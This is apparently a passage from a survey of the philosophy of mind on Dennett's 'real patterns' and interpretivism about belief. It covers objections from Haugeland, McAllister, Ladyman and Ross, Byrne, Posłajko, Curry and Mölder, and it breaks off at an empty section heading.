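This concession limits what we can conclude from the example. If Ella deliberately pulls the trigger, she presumably intends to at that moment, and Jones can hardly deny it. But it may remain undetermined whether she was already suicidal in the preceding weeks, when the two interpretations disagreed and nothing she did favoured either of them. Brown and Jones are also hypothetical. No general method can show that a series lacks a pattern, so they could never be certain that their wins and losses contained no clue for improving one interpretation or combining the two into a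 better one. But if there is no such clue, nothing else in the behaviour favours either interpretation.

### Why thermometers are the wrong comparison

Philosophers call this possibility the indeterminacy of interpretation. It extends Quine's idea that two different translation manuals might both fit everything the speakers of a language say and do, with no fact to decide between them. Davidson and Dennett both accept Quine's idea, but Davidson thinks it is almost trivial, so he compares rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales.

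Dennett thinks the comparison with temperature scales is flawed. A formula converts any Fahrenheit reading into a Celsius one, so using different scales never leads people to disagree about whether water will freeze. Brown's and Jones's interpretations of Ella can't be converted into each other this way, and the two men make different bets about what she will do. They also disagree about which parts of her behaviour are pattern and which are noise. Dennett concludes that there could be two different but equally real patterns in one person, and that an observer could choose between them only on practical grounds. He adds that he sees no serious obstacle in Davidson's philosophy to Davidson accepting this conclusion.

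This is why Dennett called his realism "mild". Where two patterns conflict, there is no further fact about which set of beliefs is the true one. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that nobody could find by cutting an object open. One critic took centres of gravity to be useful fictions, the philosopher Fred Dretske took them to be real, and each thought he was correcting Dennett. Dennett contrasts these points with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. It is just as well defined as a centre of gravity, but nobody can predict anything with it. He says that if we go so far as to call centres of gravity real, it is because they are good abstractions to use.

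In *Back from the Drawing Board* (1993), Dennett admits that the label "mild realism" was at least a tactical mistake, and declines to say which "ism" he holds. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, argues that Dennett's notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to account for our realist intuitions about the mind. He objects that Dennett never says exactly how the intentional level relates to the more physical ones.

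### Does a pattern need a perceiver?

John Haugeland, who had written with Dennett on intentionality, finds a tension in Dennett's notion of a pattern. In "Pattern and Being" he observes that Dennett sometimes treats a pattern as something recognisable, which ties it to a recogniser, and sometimes as an arrangement that exists regardless of anyone's limitations. *Real Patterns* contains both ideas. Dennett says that a pattern is by definition a candidate for pattern recognition, and two pages later that it is real whether or not anyone can find the description that reveals it.

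Dennett replies that he meant Chaitin's definition to unite the two. If a series is not random, some possible observer could recognise its pattern, and he allows that observer to be as large as the universe. By "recognise" he means only telling things apart and reacting differently to them, which a simple device can do. This keeps patterns objective but leaves very little of the link to perceivers, because if the whole universe can be an observer, saying that someone could recognise a pattern adds nothing to saying that a shorter description exists.

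Haugeland also argued that if patterns were arrangements of more basic elements, we would have to recognise the elements before we could recognise the pattern. Dennett disagrees. The words "boat" and "coat" differ only in their first letter, but someone who sees "boat" from a distance may recognise the word from its context and only then make out the "b". A device could even recognise the word without being able to recognise letters.

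Haugeland argues that we can perceive objects only if we hold them to standards they could fail to meet. A piece is a rook within a game whose rules fix how rooks move, so anyone who seems to see a rook move diagonally has reason to think she has misperceived something. For beliefs and desires, the standard is rationality. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes him as insisting that any account of objectivity must make sense of everyone being consistently wrong about something. Dennett's criterion allows for such error without appealing to shared standards, because a whole community could mistakenly see a pattern in a random series, or overlook one that would have shortened their description of the data by thousands of bits.

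But Haugeland's worry returns when we apply the criterion to people. In the frames, the dots are given before anyone looks for bars. With Ella, Dennett says that the data points stand for beliefs and the like, not bits of bodily motion. Even "she ordered the steak" describes an intentional action, so someone has already interpreted the data that the pattern is supposed to compress. We could start again from her physical movements, but nobody knows how long the bit map of a person would be, or how many bits we save by saying that she wants lunch. For people, we have to rely on the betting record instead of counting bits. That record is good evidence that there is a pattern, since betting on noise doesn't make money in the long run, but it does not measure the pattern as the bit counts measure bar code.

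### Do our interests decide what is real?

McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that the observer may matter in another way. If patterns with very different amounts of noise can all support good predictions, whether a pattern is real may depend on how much noise the observer will tolerate. We might decide to count only patterns with less than 10 per cent noise, but we cannot learn what exists from a threshold we chose for convenience. McAllister then argues that every pattern has an equal claim to be real.

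Dennett does not need a threshold of that kind, because arithmetic fixes the point at which the saving disappears. Describing a frame as bar code with 25 per cent noise still saves more than a hundred bits. McAllister also objects that the same cause can leave a pattern that compresses one set of data well and another badly, depending on what else is going on. Frames D and F are an example, since one program made both. This counts against the criterion if, as McAllister thinks, a real pattern has to be a reliable sign of a particular cause, but Dennett's claim is about the order in the data.

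Simplicity and accuracy can even be measured in the same units. Gładziejewski adds the length of a description to the length of the corrections it needs, and illustrates this with the series 0110111001101110. To keep the sums easy, he counts one bit for each wrong digit and none for the instruction to repeat. "Repeat 01 eight times" takes two bits and gets ten digits wrong, for a total of twelve. "Repeat 01101111 twice" takes eight bits and gets two digits wrong, for a total of ten. Copying out the series takes sixteen. The ten-bit description is the best of these, whatever anyone's taste. There is a better one that he does not list, because the series is 01101110 repeated twice, which takes eight bits and needs no corrections. Someone who looked harder and found it would, like Brown, see a pattern in what had been treated as noise.

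Interpreters also spend time and effort and bear the consequences of their mistakes, all of which vary from person to person. Gładziejewski accordingly treats compressibility as objective and the choice of the best compression as relative to the user's aims. Someone responsible for Ella's safety has good reason to rely on Brown's interpretation, because missing a warning would be far worse than raising a false alarm. A friend choosing a restaurant may do better with Jones's. These are reasons for using an interpretation, not evidence that it is true. Most of what Ella believes and wants is the same on both interpretations, so nobody's interests affect it. Where the two disagree and her behaviour supports both equally, Dennett would say there is no fact for anyone's interests to change.

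## Real patterns as a general account of what exists

Dennett's criterion for real patterns compares two ways of describing some data, which could come from a gas, a species or an economy as well as a mind. Since about 2000, several philosophers of science have used the criterion to answer the broader question of what exists besides the entities of fundamental physics. Some also apply it to fundamental physics itself.

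### A box of water

Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, uses a sealed box of fluid a few centimetres across to explain the problem. A physicist can describe the contents as roughly 10²⁴ particles, each with three numbers for its position and three for its velocity. She can also treat them as a continuous fluid whose density, pressure and temperature vary from place to place, and predict its flow with the Navier–Stokes equations. The problem is whether the box also contains a fluid, since the particle description includes only particles and empty space.

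Some philosophers answer that the two theories are independent and neither is more basic, but physicists have derived the fluid equations from the particle ones, so the theories can hardly be unrelated. Others say that the fluid is the particles taken together, though points scattered in empty space are not much like a smooth continuum. Instrumentalists say that only the particles exist and that "fluid" is a convenient way of talking about them. Wallace replies that the particles are not fundamental either, since physicists expect even the Standard Model, their best theory of particles, to follow from something deeper. A consistent instrumentalist would therefore have to say that nothing described by any well-tested theory exists, including people.

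Wallace thinks that a fluid is a pattern in the behaviour of its particles, and that it is real because physicists can predict and explain so much with it. He calls the general principle "Dennett's criterion": a large-scale object is a pattern, and whether the pattern is a real thing depends on the usefulness of theories that include it, above all for explanation and prediction. Light, for example, is a travelling pattern in the electromagnetic field, much as a glider is a travelling pattern in the Game of Life.

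In 2003 Wallace applied the criterion to a much more contentious case, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Before a measurement, quantum theory may describe a particle as in a combination of several states. Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that all of these states remain after the measurement, and that the instrument and the observer join the combination, with a different result in each part. Critics objected that the equations contain no "worlds". Wallace answered that they contain no tigers either, though tigers are real. Each part evolves almost independently of the others and behaves much like the ordinary world, so he concluded that the worlds are real patterns in the quantum state. This application shows how widely the criterion can be used, but it is not evidence for the criterion, since many physicists reject Everett's interpretation. Someone who finds the conclusion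 incredible could even take it as a reason to doubt the criterion.

### The rainforest and its entry rule

Quine said he had a taste for desert landscapes, meaning that he wanted to accept as few kinds of thing as possible. He hoped to make do with physical objects and sets of them. Don Ross, a philosopher and economist, preferred to accept many kinds. His *Rainforest Realism: A Dennettian Theory of Existence* (2000) extended the idea of real patterns into a general theory of what exists. On this view, anything that qualifies as a real pattern exists, whatever its scale, so a species exists just as much as a molecule does.

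A rainforest of this kind needs an entry rule, or anything at all could get in. Ross and the British philosopher James Ladyman gave one in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). In simplified form, a pattern is real if it meets two conditions:

- **Projectibility:** someone who knows the pattern can use it to predict data beyond the data in which she found it.
- **Non-redundancy:** the pattern carries information more economically than a bit map does, and no more economical real pattern would allow a physically possible device to make the same predictions.

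A rule fitted to last year's lottery numbers may match every one of them and still do no better than chance this year. Such a rule is not projectible. Dennett's "lost sock center" is not a real pattern because it is redundant. Nobody can calculate it without knowing where the socks are, and anyone who knows that learns nothing more about them from the center. A fluid is not redundant, even if someone could in principle predict its flow from its particles, because that calculation would be far longer than one that treats it as a fluid.

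Ladyman and Ross measure economy by logical depth, a concept from the physicist Charles H. Bennett. Roughly, the logical depth of a series is the number of steps a computer takes to produce it from its shortest description, not the length of that description. A short program can print a million digits of π, but it must do a lot of calculation, so the series is deep. A million random digits need a program about as long as the series, but the program only copies them out, so the series is shallow.

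Following a glider cell by cell for 400 ticks means applying the rule 10,000 times, even if an observer checks only the twenty-five cells in and around it. Someone who knows how fast gliders move needs only one division. Ladyman and Ross's account depends on this saving in work. But Bennett's measure fits their definition awkwardly, because even a long bit map counts as shallow if a computer can copy it out in very few steps. Their comparison makes more sense if we count the steps needed to work out a prediction at the bit map's level of detail.

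The reference to a physically possible device limits who can count as an observer. Dennett allowed an observer as large as the universe, but Ladyman and Ross require a pattern to be projectible from a position that something could physically occupy. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, adds that anyone who uses a theory is part of the universe and cannot include a complete description of herself in that theory.

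McAllister objects that the non-redundancy condition leaves at most one real pattern in any set of data, and that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to expect only one. If he were right, Brown's and Jones's rival interpretations of Ella could not both be real. But the condition excludes a pattern only when a more efficient one yields the same predictions. Brown and Jones make different predictions about Ella, and each is sometimes right when the other is wrong, so neither makes the other redundant.

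Projectibility raises a harder problem. In *Protecting rainforest realism* (Stanford, Humphreys and colleagues, 2010), a symposium on the 2007 book, Kyle Stanford discusses J. F. Meckel, who predicted that human embryos would have gill slits at some stage because he believed that embryos pass through the adult forms of simpler animals. The prediction succeeded, but biologists have since rejected that theory. Ladyman and Ross could reply that Meckel had found a real pattern, the resemblance between embryos of different species, but had misdescribed it. Stanford doubts that such a reply helps much, because after any change of theory someone can find something that survived it. Similarly, successful predictions are good evidence that folk psychology has found a pattern in people's behaviour, but not that it describes the pattern correctly, and Churchland could accept the first claim while denying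 the second.

### What Ladyman changes

*Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), edited by Millhouse, Petersen and Ross, is the first book devoted to real patterns. It applies the idea to physics, biology, linguistics and economics, including how to measure welfare. Dennett had planned to reply to every chapter but died before he could (Tyler Millhouse, *Real Patterns in Science and Nature*, University of Arizona College of Information Science, 2026). The editors made the book a tribute to him instead.

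Ladyman's chapter keeps the central claim that to be is to be a real pattern. He says a real pattern is something we cannot do without in the generalisations we use to predict and explain the world. But he now warns against relying on Dennett's main example, the Game of Life. The game has a bottom level, the cells, and a complete description of the cells settles everything else in it. Nobody has such a description of the actual world. Engineers can model an iron bar as continuous matter or as a lattice of atoms, and these models do not combine into one list of what exists. Different things exist at different scales, and physicists do not know whether there is a lowest scale.

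This helps with the problem that nobody has a bit map of Ella, only actions that someone has already interpreted. If other sciences also lack a complete, neutral description to start from, the lack of one for Ella does not show that beliefs are less real than the things those sciences study.

Ladyman also puts more weight on evidence from independent sources, which he calls triangulation. Temperature shows up in many different settings, while a glider shows up only in the states of cells. Scientists generally accept a new entity only once different kinds of evidence support it. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré accepted atoms after several unrelated methods had given the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of atoms in a standard quantity of matter. Geologists proposed tectonic plates to explain rocks and fossils, and accepted them after finding matching magnetic patterns on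 the ocean floor.

Beliefs seem to pass a modest version of this test. Someone who thinks it will rain may say so, take an umbrella, postpone a picnic and be surprised when the sky clears. These are different kinds of evidence, but they all come from her behaviour or her reports about herself. This makes them less independent than the methods that convinced Poincaré, which relied on quite different physical processes.

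Ladyman has also relaxed the required link to fundamental physics. Under the 2007 book's requirement, a metaphysical claim was worth taking seriously only if it showed how a hypothesis from fundamental physics and another scientific hypothesis together explain more than they do separately. Paul Humphreys objected in the symposium that many successful theories work independently of fundamental physics. Ladyman now calls the requirement problematic and suggests replacing fundamental physics with "a more fundamental theory". For beliefs, that theory could come from neuroscience, and it is much easier to imagine how beliefs connect to neuroscience than to particle physics.

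### If any pattern is real, are they all?

McAllister argues in the same volume that no entry rule can work. If he is right, calling beliefs real patterns tells us almost nothing about them. We could interpret a lectern as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world, and that interpretation would be as real as our best interpretation of Ella.

McAllister treats a pattern as one part of a data set and noise as whatever remains after we subtract the pattern. Suppose the measurements are 3, 5, 4 and 6. We can split them into the pattern 1, 2, 3, 4 and the noise 2, 3, 1, 2, or into the pattern 100, 0, 100, 0 and the noise −97, 5, −96, 6. Any series of four numbers can serve as the pattern, so there are infinitely many ways to divide the same data into pattern and noise.

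Scientists often divide one set of data into pattern and noise in several ways. Measured from a suitable reference surface, the sea is about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth rotates. It is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because mass is unevenly distributed inside the Earth. It is about twenty centimetres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, and oceanographers explain such regional differences by tides, currents, winds and the density of the water. Each pattern is noise for someone who is studying another. Likewise, astrophysicists studying stars ignored the marks that atmospheric ozone left in their measurements, until Elizabeth Griffin used those marks in 2005 to find out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

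McAllister asks which of these infinitely many divisions correspond to something in the world. He requires an answer that neither presupposes what the world contains nor depends on our preferences, and he thinks projectibility fails this test. If a pattern has 25 per cent noise in one data set and 30 per cent in the next, we learn that the noise varies, but it would be arbitrary to conclude that the pattern is unreal because the noise crossed some threshold. He then argues that every pattern must have a cause, since the world causes the whole of the data and therefore every component of it. He even suspects that the world contains as many structures as there are patterns in the data.

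His argument about causes does not work. If customers put £100 in a shop's till, they caused the whole sum. That sum equals £1,000 minus £900, but it does not follow that anybody paid £1,000. Similarly, something caused the measurements 3, 5, 4 and 6, but the series 100, 0, 100, 0 need not have had a cause.

We can also answer his objection to projectibility. If the noise in one of Dennett's frames rises from 25 to 30 per cent, describing the frame as bar code still saves about 107 bits. We can therefore treat a pattern as projectible if it continues to shorten the description of new data, even after we add the bits needed to describe the pattern itself. Someone who uses the series 100, 0, 100, 0 has to use part of her description to undo it, and has no reason to expect it to help with the next four measurements.

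Triangulation across different kinds of data strengthens this reply. The Earth's rotation affects both the height of the sea and the swing of a long pendulum, while an arbitrary series extracted from the sea data would appear in other data only by luck. In earlier work, McAllister rejected agreement between different sets of data as a criterion. But if a pattern from one kind of data allows a shorter description of another kind, that saving does not depend on anyone's preferences either.

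McAllister is still right that rainforest realism admits a great many patterns, and scientists choose among them according to what they want to find out. But it does not admit a lectern's beliefs, because attributing beliefs to a lectern makes it no simpler to describe or predict.

### How people come to see patterns

People recognised cats and predicted their neighbours long before anyone measured information in bits. Gładziejewski thinks they could do so because the brain looks for short descriptions of sensory input. His argument relies on the fact that more probable things have shorter descriptions in an efficient code, like the one for the noisy frames. In such a code, something with probability *P* takes about −log₂ *P* bits.

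Suppose a woman hears scratching at her door. She thinks there is a 1/8 chance that her cat is there and, if it is, a 1/4 chance of this sound. She thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the wind is blowing a branch against the door, but only a 1/64 chance that a branch would make this sound.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the sound, given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
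| The cat | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| A branch | 1 | 6 | 7 |

To compare the explanations with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, we multiply the two probabilities for each. The result is 1/32 for the cat and 1/128 for the branch, so the cat is four times as likely, and it also has the shorter total description. The two methods always give the same answer when the code is efficient, so a brain that searched for the most probable causes of its sensory signals would also be searching for the best way to compress them.

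Gładziejewski combines this with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and revises its model of the world when the predictions are wrong. Dennett endorsed the theory late in his career. Gładziejewski takes it to describe what the brain actually computes, but some researchers regard its equations only as a useful way to model the brain.

He uses the theory to explain why we see a cat instead of, say, an object consisting of the cat's whiskers, a pizza crust and the dust on a cupboard. The movements of a cat's paws help to predict where its body and tail will go, so it is useful to treat them as one thing. The whiskers don't help to predict anything about the dust. This also answers McAllister, because the advantage of grouping the paws with the tail comes from how they move.

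Gładziejewski limits his conclusion to patterns in sensory signals. If a computer fed exactly the same signals to someone's brain in a vat, the brain would find the same cats and doors in them. The account therefore supports a realism about the world as it appears to us, which he compares to Kant's. He mentions that researchers have applied predictive processing to how people come to see others as having mental states, but his own account is mainly about basic abilities such as perceiving objects, and leaves out culture. People learn to talk about beliefs partly from each other, so the account explains less about how we recognise beliefs than about how we recognise objects.

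### Beliefs among species and markets

Millhouse lists mental states alongside species, star clusters and markets as things we can understand as patterns. If a species can exist without being one particular arrangement of particles, the lack of a matching structure in the brain is not enough to show that beliefs don't exist. Anyone who still rejects beliefs for that reason has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't rule out species.

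Species and markets have vague boundaries, as beliefs do. According to Ladyman, the number of tectonic plates depends on exactly how geologists define them, although everyone agrees about the major ones. A biologist may find no sharp point at which one population becomes two species. The lack of a sharp line between thermostats and believers is therefore not a defect specific to beliefs.

Doubts about what it means to call a pattern real apply equally to all of these things. Wallace notes that a physicist who calls fluids real and one who merely uses the theory of fluids will do the same science. He concludes that philosophers should look to the mathematics first. Fluids exist because the equations for particles approximately yield the equations for fluids, which makes it legitimate to talk about fluids at large scales. But he says that scientists have at most fragments of such a derivation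 for thought, and that sciences other than physics rely much more on ordinary language. So beliefs cannot yet be defended this way. The case for them rests on how well people predict each other, as the case for species rested on what naturalists could predict and explain before anyone knew about DNA.

Markets are more closely connected with beliefs and desires, because economists explain them by what buyers want and what sellers expect. These explanations can be badly wrong. In the symposium, Humphreys cites experiments in which people from many societies divided money or contributed to a common fund, and models that assumed pure self-interest failed in every society. This counts against one assumption about what people want, but not against the assumption that they want things. Researchers could discover the mistake only by comparing what people did with what self-interested people would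 have done. An economist who denied that people want anything would need another way to explain why they buy and sell.

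## Whose interpretation settles what someone believes

If the best interpretation of a person determines what she believes, beliefs may seem to depend on interpreters in a way that species do not depend on biologists. Species existed before there were any biologists, and two populations do not become one species because a biologist thinks they are. Interpreters often disagree or make mistakes, so an interpretivist has to say whose interpretation counts, and whether anyone actually has to make it.

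### The ideal interpreter

Alex Byrne, in *Interpretivism* (1998), finds the same bold thesis in Dennett and Davidson. On this thesis, there is no gap between our best judgements about a person's beliefs and desires and the truth about them, and we can know this by reflection alone. To specify what counts as a best judgement, Byrne imagines an Ideal Interpreter, a human being without the usual limitations. In Dennett's version, she uses everyday methods but never loses concentration, misapplies them or gets a physical fact wrong. She could study the person through hidden cameras and notice every blink. In Davidson's version, she is his radical interpreter, who works more like an anthropologist.

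Neither interpreter may start out knowing what the person believes, because it would then be trivial that she gets it right. Byrne's formula, slightly reworded, is:

*x* believes that *p* if and only if a suitably informed Ideal Interpreter, if there were one, would attribute that belief to *x*.

This makes belief judgement-dependent. A concept is judgement-dependent if we can know by reflection alone that it applies exactly where the best judges would apply it. Moral goodness may be an example, since one might hold that a state of affairs is good exactly when an impartial observer would judge it good. Ordinary judges can still be wrong, because the standard is the ideal judge's opinion.

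Byrne's most persuasive objection is the case of a woman who glimpses a rabbit in long grass while walking alone in a forest. She thinks "a rabbit", gives no sign of having seen it, and has forgotten it by the end of the walk. She believed that there was a rabbit ahead, because she would have told a rabbit hunter about it if she had met one a moment later. But she moved exactly as she would have if she had missed the rabbit, so an interpreter who knows everything she actually did will be undecided about whether she had the belief. If she later says sincerely that she saw no rabbits, the interpreter may even conclude that she never had it.

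To get this right, the interpreter has to know what the woman would have done in situations that never arose. Byrne points out that ordinary interpreters and anthropologists have no stock of such knowledge, so an interpreter who had it would not be an idealised version of either.

Byrne also considers a weaker thesis, on which the interpreter may miss some beliefs but is never wrong about those she attributes. This thesis has the same problem. A man who says there is a cup on the table and reaches for it when the tea is ready may suspect that the cup is an illusion and want to hide that he has seen through the trick. The interpreter can rule this out only if she knows what he would do in other circumstances.

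These cases count against a theory that ties beliefs to what an observer could find out. They count much less against the idea that a person's beliefs are a pattern in what she does and would do, because what the woman would have told the hunter is part of that pattern. Byrne says he is not attacking the view that mental facts depend on behavioural dispositions.

### Posłajko's dilemma

In 2020 Krzysztof Posłajko turned doubts about the interpreter into a dilemma. He credits it to Byrne, although Byrne's own paper sets out separate objections instead. The dilemma goes roughly as follows:

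1. What a person believes depends on what some interpreter judges, or would judge, that she believes.
2. The interpreter has either ordinary human abilities or ideal ones.
3. If her abilities are ordinary, her judgement settles the matter even when the evidence has misled her, so she can never be wrong about what someone else believes. But people are often wrong about this.
4. If her abilities are ideal, her judgements have too little to do with the ones people actually make, and interpretivism was supposed to be about the everyday practice of attributing beliefs.
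5. Interpretivism therefore either rules out ordinary mistakes or loses touch with ordinary interpretation.

The third premise is hard to deny. The fourth is weaker, because an ideal can be the standard people aim at even if nobody reaches it. Surveyors, for example, try to find a field's true area even though they never measure it perfectly.

Posłajko aims the dilemma at interpretivists who are also deflationists about existence. A deflationist thinks that something exists if the conditions for using its name are met, and that there is no deeper question to ask. If a boulder is a rock more than 25.6 centimetres across, then boulders exist if there is at least one rock of that size. A woman has the belief that it will rain if "believes that it will rain" correctly applies to her. This account of existence helps interpretivists answer the charge that they treat beliefs as useful fictions,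 and Posłajko accepts it. But nobody thinks that interpretation turns a rock into a boulder, so he asks what it adds in the case of belief. If the interpretivist answers that belief is judgement-dependent, she faces the dilemma. If she doesn't, her view seems to be no different from ordinary deflationism.

### Curry's models

In *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, Devin Curry rejects the first premise. He distinguishes an interpreter's judgement about a person from her model of what someone with a certain belief is like. In his example, George pretends to be an ethical vegetarian to impress his new boss, Nadia. He refuses meat around her and denounces factory farming, so she concludes he believes eating meat is wrong. But on Nadia's own model, someone who believes this also avoids burgers when he is alone and means what he says about farms. George doesn't fit that model, so he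 lacks the belief and Nadia's judgement is wrong.

Curry calls beliefs model-dependent. To have a belief is to fit, closely enough, an actual interpreter's model of someone who has it, whether or not anyone judges that you do. So people can be wrong about what you believe. But Curry allows that models may vary from one interpreter to another. Suppose Nadia's brother thinks that anyone who feels guilty whenever he eats meat believes eating it is wrong, while Nadia thinks guilt is not enough. A guilty meat-eater then has the belief on her brother's model but not on hers, so there may seem to be no fact about what he believes.

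Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, explain why this does not follow. They consider a proposal on which, when Smith says that John believes it is raining, Smith means that John is in the state that would normally cause Smith to say "it's raining". Every attribution of belief then involves the interpreter. But John either is in that state or is not, and if he is, what Smith says is true. Belief would be a relation between a person, her mental state, its content and an interpreter, and adding the interpreter does not make the relation less factual. In the same way, whether a shop is on the left depends on which way someone is facing, but people can still be wrong about it. It is likewise a fact that the guilty meat-eater fits the brother's model but not Nadia's.

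Fodor and Lepore use this point against Dennett. If attributions of belief can be relative to an interpreter and still be fully factual, their relativity is no reason to be less than a realist about belief. They also find it unacceptable that the proposal makes what a person can believe depend on what her interpreter can say. A three-year-old who hears his father talking about "the analytic/synthetic distinction" may realise that his father has beliefs about it that he himself could not express, but on the proposal this sensible thought is self-contradictory.

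Curry can avoid that result, because the father or another adult can supply the model. But he requires that some actual interpreter have one. He says that if our ancestors had beliefs before anyone could interpret anyone, they had them relative to our models, and that apart from those models they may have had only dispositions. It seems odd that whether someone believed there was a lion nearby should depend on people born thousands of years later. Our models may explain why we count certain dispositions as a belief, but the dispositions would have existed without them.

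Interpreters might also matter because they hold people to a standard of rationality that nobody fully meets, so that every interpretation involves some pretence. Fodor and Lepore reply that prediction often needs no such standard. A customer expects her newspaper tomorrow because the newsboy reliably does what he intends, and she has never asked whether delivering it is rational for him. This fits Stich's point about the boy who gave him the wrong change. But the customer has already attributed an intention to the newsboy, and Davidson introduced the principle of charity to explain how anyone could do that.

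### Mölder's canonical ascription

Bruno Mölder keeps a larger role for interpretation. In *Belief*, he argues that a person has exactly those mental states that are "canonically ascribable" to her. An ascription is canonical if it combines the evidence coherently and would need no revision if someone actually made it. The evidence includes the person's behaviour, her background, what is affecting her senses and other mental states we can ascribe to her. Nadia's ascription is not canonical, because she would have to withdraw it if she saw George eating a burger at home. Mölder accepts a range of good ascriptions that ordinary people could reach, and does not require the one an ideal interpreter would make.

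Mölder also answers the question about boulders. Once geologists have agreed on a minimum size, anyone with a tape measure can tell whether a rock is a boulder. But judging whether someone has a belief always requires a skilled interpreter to fit different kinds of evidence together, and nobody can write that skill down as a set of rules. He concludes that interpretation is part of what it takes to have a belief.

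Posłajko, in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, replies that this may show only that beliefs are harder to detect than boulders, which almost everyone accepts. He seems right. A doctor diagnosing a rare disease may also have to weigh many kinds of evidence with a skill she cannot fully describe, but the patient has the disease whether or not she can diagnose it. And Nadia would have to revise her ascription because of a fact about George, that he eats burgers.

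### An interpretation without an interpreter

Dennett's position is easier to defend if a person's beliefs depend on which interpretation is best, regardless of who makes it. He ties belief to the most predictive interpretation of a person, and in *Real Patterns*, which Byrne does not discuss, he allows that a pattern can exist without anyone finding it. Nadia is therefore wrong because there is a better interpretation of George, one that predicts what he eats at home. This is true even if nobody has thought of that interpretation, so the theory does not depend on Nadia being infallible or on an idealised version of her.

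Byrne might object that this is no longer interpretivism, since he reserves the name for views on which the interpreter is indispensable. A defender of Dennett can give up the name, but must accept that the interpretation covers what a person would do as well as what she does. Otherwise the view can't account for the rabbit belief. People are then even less like the printed frames, where all nine hundred dots are on the page.

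Byrne does not count David Lewis as an interpretivist, because Lewis asks how the physical facts about Karl determine what he believes, not how anyone could find out. Robert Williams develops Lewis's approach in stages in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). On his account, biological functions first give perceptions and intentions their content. A person's beliefs and desires are then the ones that make the best sense of how she acts given what she perceives, and the meanings of words come last. Adam Pautz also starts with experience, but doubts that facts about function or about causal links to the surroundings can explain what experiences represent. He explains it by consciousness instead. If he is right, what the walker believed about the rabbit depends partly on what she consciously saw, and not only on a pattern in her dispositions.

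### Existing without being real

Posłajko agrees that people have beliefs and that many attributions of belief are true, but in *Unreal Beliefs* (2024) he argues that beliefs, though they exist, are not real. He counts a kind of thing as real only if its members are objectively similar, it plays a part in causal explanations, and more fundamental properties help to explain it. He takes this idea of naturalness from Lewis and treats it as a matter of degree.

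Posłajko draws a comparison with heads of state. Heads of state clearly exist, and diplomats need the category to decide who should be greeted and how. But one may be a ceremonial president and another close to a dictator, and nobody expects to discover surprising general truths about heads of state as such. Posłajko says the same of valves, which have little in common beyond what the definition of a valve requires. Predators, by contrast, seem to share many further properties, so they may be a natural kind even though they are defined by what they do.

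Posłajko thinks people who share a belief are more like valves. In an example he takes from Crispin Wright, two people believe that the sea is cold, but one refuses to bathe and the other, who loves cold water, plunges in. What a belief leads someone to do depends so much on her other beliefs and desires that Posłajko doubts we can learn much that holds for everyone who believes that the sea is cold. He admits that future research could prove him wrong, but thinks realists have to produce the evidence.

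A journal symposium on the book drew several objections. Tadeusz Zawidzki compares being a believer to a social role such as motherhood, which communities keep stable by expecting certain behaviour of the people in it. Such expectations could make believers similar enough to form a natural kind. Posłajko replies that the role of someone who believes the sea is cold demands very little, since people tolerate almost any behaviour from her as long as she says it is cold.

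Witold Hensel thinks natural kinds are the wrong test of whether beliefs are real. A realist who learns that beliefs lack some supposedly essential feature can always say that scientists were wrong about what beliefs are like, so no discovery would count against her. Looser definitions of a natural kind make it partly a matter of convention which kinds are real. Hensel would return to Churchland's question of whether folk psychology is true. Posłajko answers that the debate is about states that both have content and cause behaviour. If there are no such states, he says, the realist has lost, even if she decides to call something else a belief.

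Mölder also objects to Posłajko's claim that people mistakenly take beliefs to be internal causes of behaviour and should revise their concept of belief. Posłajko holds that a realist's concept of belief must match the facts. Mölder points out that the revised concept will match them, so Posłajko will then count as a realist by his own standard. Mölder thinks it is enough to deny that beliefs are a natural kind, without accusing anyone of a mistake. Posłajko grants that he could deny this without claiming that people are mistaken, but he keeps the claim because he wants to preserve Churchland's idea that people are importantly wrong about their own minds.

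In *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, Curry argues that beliefs are real by Posłajko's own definition. Poisons have no chemical property in common, but they all harm living things, and doctors and assassins have good reason to group them together. Beliefs, he says, resemble each other in how they fit interpreters' models and in what they allow interpreters to do. Suppose Jan and Lena both think Poland will qualify for the World Cup, and their friend Alicja bets on which team they will back. If she is wrong about what they believe, she will probably lose the bet. So the success of her attribution depends on something about Jan and Lena, not just on her habit of attributing beliefs.

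Posłajko replies that an attribution can be true without belonging to a kind that supports surprising generalisations. For example, "she is a head of state" is often true, but heads of state are not such a kind. This is correct, but Alicja's bet does not rely on a generalisation about everyone who expects Poland to qualify. She also knows how much Jan and Lena like to gamble and which odds they would accept. Her interpretation of her friends helps her predict what they will do next, so it can be projectible in Ladyman and Ross's sense even if people who share their belief have little else in common. Posłajko could therefore be right about kinds, and Jan's belief could still be a real pattern in Jan.

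Posłajko also makes a stronger claim, that explicitly attributing beliefs adds little to people's ability to predict each other. If true, this would threaten Dennett's view. Posłajko suspects that people predict each other mostly through processes below the level of conscious thought. But those processes would also have to detect some regularity in Jan's behaviour, and Alicja can often pass on what she has learned by telling a stranger what Jan believes.

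Mölder (2018) recalls in *Mind Re-ascribed* that Dennett once compared the concepts of folk psychology to the concept of dust. Scientists could not discover that dust is really something else, or that there is none, because dust has no hidden nature. If beliefs are like dust in this respect, the middle ground between Fodor and Churchland does not need them to form a natural kind. It also doesn't need an interpreter with the final word, but it does need a person's actions and dispositions to contain an order that makes some interpretations of her better than others. Where there is no such order, it gives no answer about what she believes.

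## Whether beliefs need matching states inside the head

Something must produce the order that interpreters find in a person's actions and dispositions. Fodor thought that only inner states corresponding to her beliefs could produce it. Other philosophers have imagined things that behave just as believers do but have the wrong kind of machinery inside, or none. If these things lack beliefs, behaviour alone cannot make someone a believer.

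### Why belief talk works

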